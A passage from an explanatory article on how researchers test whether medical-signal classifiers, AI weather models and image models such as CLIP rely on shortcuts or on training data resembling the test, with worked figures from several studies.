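where p is the share of test recordings with that combination and π is the share the testers want. In a hypothetical test set of 200 recordings, where most ill patients were recorded on device A, the weights would be:

| | Recordings | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A, ill | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Device A, healthy | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Device B, ill | 20 | 4 | 80 |
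| Device B, healthy | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

The weighting reverses only the link between device and illness. The recordings are unchanged, and there are still 100 ill patients, 100 healthy ones and 100 recordings from each device. However, the result is less precise because 40 recordings now carry 80% of the weight. It is about as uncertain as a result from 62 equally weighted recordings.

If A is the AUROC of a head, "aligned" means the original association and "reversed" the opposite one, the excess vulnerability is

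G = [A_aligned(exposed) − A_reversed(exposed)] − [A_aligned(control) − A_reversed(control)].

The subtraction is needed because reversing the association can make the task harder for any head. For example, device A's healthy patients might be older than device B's and so look more like ill patients. This difficulty affects the control head too, so G measures only the additional loss from training with the association.

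### A shortcut planted in brain recordings

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tested the procedure on a case where they knew the answer. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the voltage between electrodes on the scalp and a reference, which can be one electrode, the ears or the average of all electrodes. The researchers recalculated each recording with all three references, which doesn't change the patient's brain activity or diagnosis. In the exposed head's training data, 60% of the abnormal recordings used one reference, compared with about 7% of the normal ones.

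They repeated this with each reference in turn and with ten encoders. Five had learned only to make the diagnosis, and five had also learned to reconstruct missing parts of the signal. The table shows average AUROC on 185 test recordings.

| Encoder | Head | Aligned | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Exposed | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.628 |
| Diagnosis only | Control | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
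| With reconstruction | Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| With reconstruction | Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

The exposed heads' AUROC fell by 0.20 and 0.22, while the control heads' AUROC did not fall. The exposed heads look better on aligned data, so a developer who compared both types on a random test set would have chosen the wrong one. For one normal recording, an exposed head's estimated probability of an abnormality was 0.76 with the average reference and below 0.19 with either of the other references. The control head's estimates ranged only from 0.32 to 0.36.

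To repair the exposed heads, the researchers looked at how the three versions of each training recording differed in the embedding. Averaged over many recordings, these differences give the directions that encode the reference, and three references give two directions. They removed both from each embedding h by computing

T(h) = h − W⁺UUᵀW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding, W rescales embeddings so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, U contains the directions to remove, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The heads stayed the same.

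G fell to within 0.003 of zero for every encoder. Removing two random directions hardly changed G, so the repair didn't work merely by discarding information. Mussabayeva and colleagues certify a repair only if it outperforms all such random removals and barely lowers ordinary performance. To meet the second condition, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in AUROC must show a loss no larger than a limit they set beforehand, here 0.02. The average change was no more than 0.001, and both repairs passed.

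### Three verdicts on heart recordings

The heart recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The main test used 8,888 ECGs from two devices at one site. With one device 82% of the recordings were normal, and with the other only 29%. This association between device and diagnosis occurred naturally in the data. No heartbeat had been recorded on both devices, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding for each diagnosis from the embeddings of ECGs with that diagnosis, then searched what remained for the single direction that best separated the devices.

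They audited two encoders, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, with a permitted loss of 0.01 AUROC.

| Encoder and devices | G before repair | G after repair | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, main pair | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, repair certified |
| ECGFounder, pair at another site | 0.00007 | not tried | not tried | No reliance |
| CLEF-Small, main pair | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, repair refused |

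At the other site, device and diagnosis were almost unrelated (odds ratio 1.04), so the exposed head had no shortcut to learn. The researchers applied a reversal as strong as the one in the main test and still found almost no excess vulnerability, which suggests that the weighting doesn't create false alarms.

For CLEF-Small, the repair removed 63% of the excess vulnerability, more than any of 100 random removals. But the direction that revealed the device also held information about heart disease. Removing it lowered the control head's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.817 on data where device and diagnosis were unrelated, so routinely deleting device information would have made the model worse at diagnosis. The repaired exposed head scored 0.828 on the same data, so using the unrepaired control head would have been better.

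The device label also reflects more than hardware, because the hospital used the two devices in different years and for different patients. A head given only each patient's age and sex and the year of the recording had a G of 0.061, well above ECGFounder's. When the researchers kept only ECGs that a person had validated, G fell to 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, both below the 0.01 minimum they set for calling a result reliance. These figures are rough, because the smallest combination of device and diagnosis then had only seven recordings in a test fold, but they make the positive verdicts less secure.

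### Two kinds of evidence that do not prove reliance

Researchers often infer that a model depends on the source because its performance drops on data from a new source, or because a second classifier, called a probe, can identify the source from the embedding. But a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the source. In the brain recordings, a probe identified the reference from the reconstruction encoders' embeddings 92% of the time. The exposed and control heads received the same embeddings, but only the exposed head used this information. In the heart recordings, the device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's embeddings than from CLEF-Small's, yet ECGFounder's head relied less on the device information.

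A drop in performance can have causes other than a shortcut. ECGFounder's exposed head lost 0.065 AUROC when the association reversed, but the control head lost 0.041, so well over half of the drop did not come from training on the association. A shortcut can also exist without lowering scores in an ordinary transfer test. Heads trained on one EEG reference and tested on another scored the same before and after the researchers removed the two directions, so that test did not reveal what the exposed heads had learned.

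Nor do the two measures agree with each other. Mussabayeva and colleagues measured how much better a probe predicts the source than the sources' frequencies alone do, in bits per recording:

information = average of log₂ [q(u | h) / q₀(u)],

where q is the probability the probe gives to the true source u and q₀ is that source's frequency in training. They compared this with AUROC on a source the head had not trained on. The brain data here are responses called P300 from three experiments, and the heart data come from three PTB-XL sites.

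| Data | Encoder | Information about the source | AUROC on a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | Trained on the task | 0.485 | 0.816 |
| P300 | Trained to reconstruct the signal | 0.917 | 0.628 |
| P300 | CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.547 |
| Heart | Trained on the task | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| Heart | Trained to reconstruct the signal | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| Heart | ECGFounder | 0.284 | 0.859 |
| Heart | MERL | 0.342 | 0.874 |

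The encoders that revealed most about the source did worst on new sources in the P300 data, but in the heart data the encoder that revealed least did worst. The P300 figures are imprecise because the 15,312 test trials came from only four people, but the heart data alone refute a general rule that encoders do worse on new sources when they reveal more about the source.

In the pneumonia study, the evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital was that the pooled score rose when the researchers changed the pneumonia rates. A network could also identify the hospital in 99.95% of NIH images, but that did not prove that the pneumonia network used this information.

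### Which source labels the test needs

To reverse an association between diagnosis and source, testers must know both for every training and test record. They also need patient identifiers, which the Indiana X-rays lacked, to keep any patient from appearing in both the training and test sets. DeconDTN's methods also require source labels in the development data, but not when the model is in use.

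Every combination of source and diagnosis must also occur in the data. The main heart test had at least 83 ECGs for each combination in every test fold. In the COVID-19 set that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, the positive images all came from one collection and the negative images from another, so two of the four combinations were empty and weighting them would mean dividing by zero. Even with complete labels, developers could not separate disease from source in such data. They would have to collect COVID-19 images and negative ones from the same hospitals.

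For brain and heart recordings, Mussabayeva and colleagues recommend keeping:

- the maker and model of the device, and its software version if available;
- the reference or leads, and the positions of the electrodes;
- the sampling rate and any later resampling;
- filters, removal of artefacts and other processing;
- signal quality and missing channels;
- the site, the protocol and the unit (patient or recording) by which the data were split.

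The date and the patient's age and sex belong with these, because without them the researchers could not have found that the "device" label partly reflected the year of the recording. The labels also have to be detailed enough. At Mount Sinai, testing for the difference between the wards and the emergency department requires a label for the department or the make of the X-ray machine, not just the hospital.

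## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

Weather researchers have more control over their training data than the researchers in the medical studies, who mostly had to take the data as they found them. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Every record has a date and a place, so a team can find the strongest storms, delete them and retrain the model.

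In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained weather models without the strongest storms to find out whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example.

### Five training sets

The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere, predicts their values six hours later and uses its own prediction as the next input. The training data ran from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, which falls as a storm gets stronger. They removed every global snapshot in which this pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on the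 five-category hurricane scale. They also removed the two snapshots before each of these, because the model would otherwise have been trained to predict the storm from them.

For comparison, they made a training set of the same size and seasonal mix by removing other snapshots at random. They made two more by removing strong cyclones from a single ocean basin each. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5.

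| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter, none with a strong tropical cyclone | Similar to full |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Those with a strong cyclone there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
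| None in the North Atlantic | Those with a strong cyclone there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The researchers trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and random versions fell below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that they were wrong.

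Across all 20 storms, the version trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well until the real pressure approached 988 hPa, close to the edge of its training data. Its storms then almost stopped strengthening. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than that level, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the tracks of Category 5 storms.

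### Strength and location

The model's training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, from mid-latitude storms. These didn't help, probably because such storms work differently. A tropical cyclone draws energy from the heat released by condensing water, while a mid-latitude storm draws on the temperature contrast between air masses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

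Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The version trained without any from the western Pacific forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the full version. So FourCastNet could generalize from strong storms in one place to similar storms elsewhere, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

The experiment removed Category 3, 4 and 5 storms from the training data, so it doesn't show whether a model that has seen Category 4 storms can forecast a Category 5. That smaller gap between training and test matters more in practice, because existing models have trained on strong storms. Sun and colleagues also tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, though they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way.

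### Why they retrained the model

The full version also made Category 5 storms too weak. On its own, that result could be because such storms are rare in the training data, because neural networks tend to smooth out sharp features, or because some storms are hard for any model to predict. Testing a finished model can't distinguish between these explanations.

The retrained versions faced the same storms from the same starting states, with the same network design. Let p be the lowest pressure in a forecast. The effect of removing strong cyclones is

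average of [p(no strong cyclones) − p(random removal)],

taken over storms, starting states and networks. Anything that makes a storm hard to predict affects both terms. The two training sets are also the same size, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the difference. What remains is whether the training data contained strong tropical cyclones.

The researchers had to train each network from random weights because an existing FourCastNet had already learned from the storms. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days for all 25, which is more than further training of an existing network would have taken. The researchers published the networks and the dates removed from each training set, so others can check which storms each network had seen. The same design works for images, where researchers have removed pictures resembling the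 test set from web-scale training data.

### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

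Although the rain was out-of-distribution for Dubai, the models had trained on similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm. They therefore did not have to extrapolate from Dubai's weaker storms. Sun and colleagues call learning about one place from similar events in another "translocation".

Retraining GraphCast from random weights would have been very expensive, so researchers continued its training on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in storms of the same type outside Dubai. The new version forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although it still predicted winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

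This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere influences the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast could not extrapolate. Capping storms, rather than removing them, gives a model false examples in which even the most violent storm brings no more than 30 mm. A model that could extrapolate might learn from these examples not to forecast more than that.

GraphCast also underestimated extreme rainfall that resembled its training data. For the five heaviest rainfalls of this type in 2020–2023, each at least 90 mm, it forecast between 30 and 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of the underestimation to smoothing, which they also blame for most of FuXi's error in Dubai.

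### A quarter of a million broken records

One storm can't show how often AI models cope with unprecedented weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on a large scale. For each land location s and calendar month m, they defined the heat record as the highest temperature x in the ERA5 data from 1979–2017:

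r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m.

They defined cold and wind records in the same way. In 2020 the weather broke 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heat wave breaks records at many neighbouring locations and times.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi mostly beat HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on temperature. They and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts could not go far beyond the old record.

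Selecting events by their outcome can produce part of this pattern. These AI models forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect average will be too low, on average, in cases where the outcome is a record high. This selection also favours any model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Averaging is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap was widest at short range, when there is least uncertainty.

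The GraphCast version behind the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, and a version adapted for operational use was trained on data from 2016–2021, which includes the test year. Some of the "unprecedented" events were therefore not new to these models. This should have helped them, which strengthens the finding that they did worse than HRES. If they had done better, it would have been impossible to tell whether they had extrapolated.

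Newer models forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that two of them, GenCast and FGN, beat numerical models on record-breaking heat, where older AI models did worse. It recommends retraining without extreme events to find out how far their forecasts depend on similar events in the training data, which better scores alone can't show.

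### 178 cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength. It compared the three models with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs a model many times from slightly different starting states. For 125 storms from 2021–2023, it used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, it used FGN and a version of GenCast, both trained further on ECMWF's more detailed operational data.

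To score the location forecasts, they turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability density and took the negative logarithm of its value at the storm's true position. Lower scores are better. The results for 2025 were:

| | FGN | GenCast | IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the storm appeared | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Average location score | 12.13 | 12.55 | 13.06 |
| Storms located better than by IFS-ENS | about 90% | 78% | – |

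The difference of 0.93 between FGN and IFS-ENS means FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as IFS-ENS did (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5). The location scores cover the 41 storms that appeared in enough runs of every model. The advantage over IFS-ENS was smaller in 2021–2023, when GenCast beat it on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%.

FGN and GenCast also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. They reproduced the relation between peak wind and lowest pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational data. But both underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. The FGN and GenCast ensembles also varied too little, so the real wind was too often stronger than in any of the runs.

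These results address the earlier findings only in part. The newer models can beat a leading physics-based system at forecasting where a dangerous storm will go, but nobody removed any storms from their training data, so the results don't show that the models can forecast storms stronger than those they were trained on. FourCastNet forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms just as well when its training data had no strong cyclones, so accurate tracks are little evidence that a model can extrapolate to stronger storms. The weak winds are consistent with the earlier studies.

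The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5's cyclones are too weak, and FGN and GenCast forecast winds closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational data they trained on later. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 is the cause. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms in 2023–2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. AI models therefore don't always forecast winds that are too weak, but this model too had past storms to learn from.

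### Making storms that never happened

Few storms on record fall outside the range of a model's training data, so testers may want to create some. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They looked for a small change to the weather on 22 September that would have made Fiona a storm like Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012.

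They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned correction. It is differentiable, meaning that a computer can work out how a small change in any starting value would alter the forecast. The search runs a two-day forecast, measures how far the result is from the target, adjusts the starting values slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. It minimises

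J = (z − g)² + (a/N) Σ (T − T₀)² + (b/N) Σ (Z₁ − Z₀)².

The first term compares z, a measure of the pressure forecast at the chosen point on the coast, with a very low target g. The second keeps the starting temperatures T close to the real ones, T₀. The third limits how much the pressure pattern changes in the first hour, from Z₀ to Z₁, which prevents the search from filling the starting state with noise. N is the number of points in each sum, and a and b set the strength of the second and third terms.

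Fiona now turned west and reached the coast with a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same method worked for four other hurricanes. The result depends on the value of a, which the researchers chose. Making it five times larger gave a storm of about 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gave 896 hPa.

A search like this will exploit any error in the weather model that makes the storm stronger, so testers have to check that the storm could really occur. Hakim and Agrawal made three checks:

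- They ran the same starting state on two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned parts had separate training. The storm reached almost the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa.
- They compared the cold air that merged with the hurricane with weather-balloon records. It reached −22°C, slightly colder than the record of −21°C at one Virginia station for that time of year.
- They made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures. None produced a storm remotely like this one, so it is probably very unlikely, though that doesn't make it impossible.

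The main weakness is the grid, whose points are about 300 km apart, too far to represent the core of a hurricane. The model gave the real Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa or higher, when it was around 930. Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the forecasts with a detailed physics-based model. Testers would need such a model anyway, because a storm that never happened has no observed outcome to compare with a forecast, so their test would measure agreement with the physics-based model. They would also have to search the tested model's training data for similar storms anywhere in the world, or they might treat a storm as entirely new when it isn't, as happened with Dubai's rain.

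Testers can also check whether wind and pressure balance as they do in real cyclones. Away from the surface, the inward force from a cyclone's pressure gradient roughly equals the combined outward forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld 96 of the most extreme stretches of rainfall in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained their storm generator, StormGen, on the rest. Given the first hours of a withheld storm, StormGen produced storms beyond the limit of its training data. Typically, about a third came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak intensity.

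StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's in one respect, so its result may not contradict FourCastNet's. StormGen was told to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that one would develop. Tsao and colleagues also checked whether StormGen was copying its training data. Its storms were about as far from the nearest training example as real storms outside the training data were.

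None of these storms comes with a probability, which testers need to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, obtained probabilities by using an AI model to guide a physics-based one. They ran 400 simulations of a summer month, repeatedly copied those that the AI model predicted would lead to a heat wave, and stopped those less likely to do so. They then corrected for this selection to calculate the frequency of each event. The frequencies matched those from 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for heat waves expected less than once in 10,000 years, and the weather patterns before and during the heat waves were similar. However, the physics-based model was simplified, and they did not test how closely its rarest heat waves resemble real ones.

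## Image models whose training data already contain the test's surprises

A test set can stop being out-of-distribution if developers start training models on data that resemble it. This happened to ImageNet-C, long the standard test of whether image classifiers can handle damaged images.

### Fifteen ways to damage a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C as a test for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They took ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from its training set, and applied 15 computer-generated corruptions:

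- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of every photograph. To score a model on corruption c, they added up its error rates E over the five severities s and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

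CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet).

ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean photographs, while AlexNet misclassified 43.5%. ResNet-50's score averaged 0.77 over the 15 corruptions. But corruption raised its error rate by about 5% more than it raised AlexNet's, so the newer network was more accurate but no less sensitive to corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test how models handle image corruptions absent from their training data, as people do with a new Instagram filter. They discouraged training on the test's 15 corruptions and asked anyone who did to say so, but they allowed any additional training sets. This was harmless while models were trained mainly on ImageNet, whose photographs people had checked. Researchers who train on hundreds of millions of unchecked images can't easily tell whether those images include the corruptions.

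### What the web contains

CLIP is trained on captioned images and learns to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million image-caption pairs, and other researchers trained open versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size scraped from the web.

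Websites compress and shrink pictures so that pages load faster. People upload blurred snapshots and photographs of fog, and shops and teachers post clip art. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similarly damaged images for all four groups of corruption. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP's training data probably included most of the image styles in existing tests.

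If a model's training data already contain the kinds of image damage used in ImageNet-C, a high score on that test may mean that the model handles unfamiliar damage well, or that it saw many examples of this damage in training.

### Six distortions meant to be new

Li and colleagues tried to restore the test's original purpose with six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as birds, boats and chairs, which gave about 131,000 test images. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

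The study tested 58 vision models and 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, while ViT-H was trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
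|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Digital "glitches" | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Overlaid stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The last column comes from a check that the task was possible. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose on all six. Most of the test pictures had evidently kept enough information to be classified. The check also shows how much a score can depend on training on the distortions. Accuracy on the same mosaic test images rose from 45% to 81%.

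The model EVA-G had the highest average, 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat people on unfamiliar distortions. The human benchmark is a little weak because each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" for each is the best of about six. The models may also succeed in a different way from people. At the highest intensity, stickers covered 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identified it from what remained of the background.

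To check that the distortions were new, they compared the embeddings of LAION's images with those of each test set. They used the Fréchet inception distance,

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2}),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the embeddings vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but not that it is wholly new. FID compares collections as a whole, so LAION could contain thousands of photo mosaics and pieces of glitch art without much effect on the figure. Li and colleagues also cite the greater difficulty of LAION-C as evidence of novelty, which is weaker still, because a picture can be hard for a model that has seen thousands like it. And none of these comparisons involves the undisclosed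 training data of GPT-4o or Gemini.

The choice of test affects which model looks best. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six was ranked in the opposite order on the second test.

### Removing the closest matches

LAION-C changes the test, but researchers can instead change the training data, as weather researchers did when they deleted strong storms from it and retrained. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for two tests of unusual styles: ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-R, which has about 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

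CLIP may well have seen much of this material in training. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those least similar to any image in it.

The researchers first removed repeated images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity s of two images by the angle between their CLIP embeddings. For each test image t, they then deleted every LAION image x for which

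s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all z in ImageNet's training set.

What remained was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. They trained a new CLIP from scratch on each reduced set.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

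Removing the training images that closely matched the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly, based on the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and on sketches. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. The researchers concluded that the scale and diversity of its training data had allowed CLIP to learn more general features.

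### Removing drawings altogether

Deleting the sketches of terriers that most resemble those in the test leaves other sketches of dogs, cats and chairs in the training data. The researchers knew this, but removing a whole style would have required a classifier that recognises it, and they doubted that anyone could fairly decide what counts as that style.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They classed images with fine, realistic texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and collages and pictures that were mainly text as ambiguous.

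The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged to it. These strict thresholds leave out many images of uncertain type. From the 200 million images, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, some of which mixed photographs with drawings.

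The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on a different set of 57 million images. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

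When renditions were removed from its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The filter had also removed ambiguous images, which could have caused the loss, but putting back only the renditions restored the accuracy.

Even 17.8% may be too high an estimate for a model trained without any drawings. In a separate set of labelled images, about 5% of those the classifier marked as natural were actually ambiguous or renditions. If the rate is the same among the 57 million, they include nearly 3 million such images.

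On most rendition tests, a CLIP model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The 2023 paper concluded that CLIP generalises well beyond its training data, and the 2024 paper explicitly rejects that conclusion. Their measurements are compatible because the papers tested different things. The 2023 paper deleted close matches to test whether CLIP needs pictures that closely resemble those in the test, while the 2024 paper deleted every rendition to test whether it needs any pictures in that style.

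According to the later classifier, at least 6.4% of the training set still consisted of renditions after the earlier filter had removed 12.4 million images. That is about 12 million renditions, compared with 16 million before filtering. A model can learn a good deal about drawings from that many examples, even if none closely resembles a test image.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on photographs with controlled additions of images in other styles, keeping the training sets comparable in size. They tested every model on sketches from the same categories.

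| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of categories not in this test | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of other styles gave about 43% of the improvement that came from also training on sketches of the tested categories. So the 2023 paper was partly right about diversity, and the 2024 paper was right that diversity doesn't replace examples of the style itself. The benefit also depends on the style, as other styles hardly helped with "quickdraw" pictures, which are very simple line drawings.

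In the third row, training on some sketches surprisingly gave slightly lower accuracy than training on none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned to assume that a sketch always shows one of the categories sketched in its training data. When they trained it on sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A training-data record with only the entry "contains sketches" would not show what the sketches depict.

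Training data on the same subject as the test data does not always help a model. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sorted tables of data into subject areas by hand and found that models did no better when their training and test tables came from the same area. But in forecasting, *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found signs that familiarity with a subject area still helped pretrained models, even on data newer than any of the models. Researchers have to find out by experiment which similarities between training and test data matter.

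### The same tests in 2026

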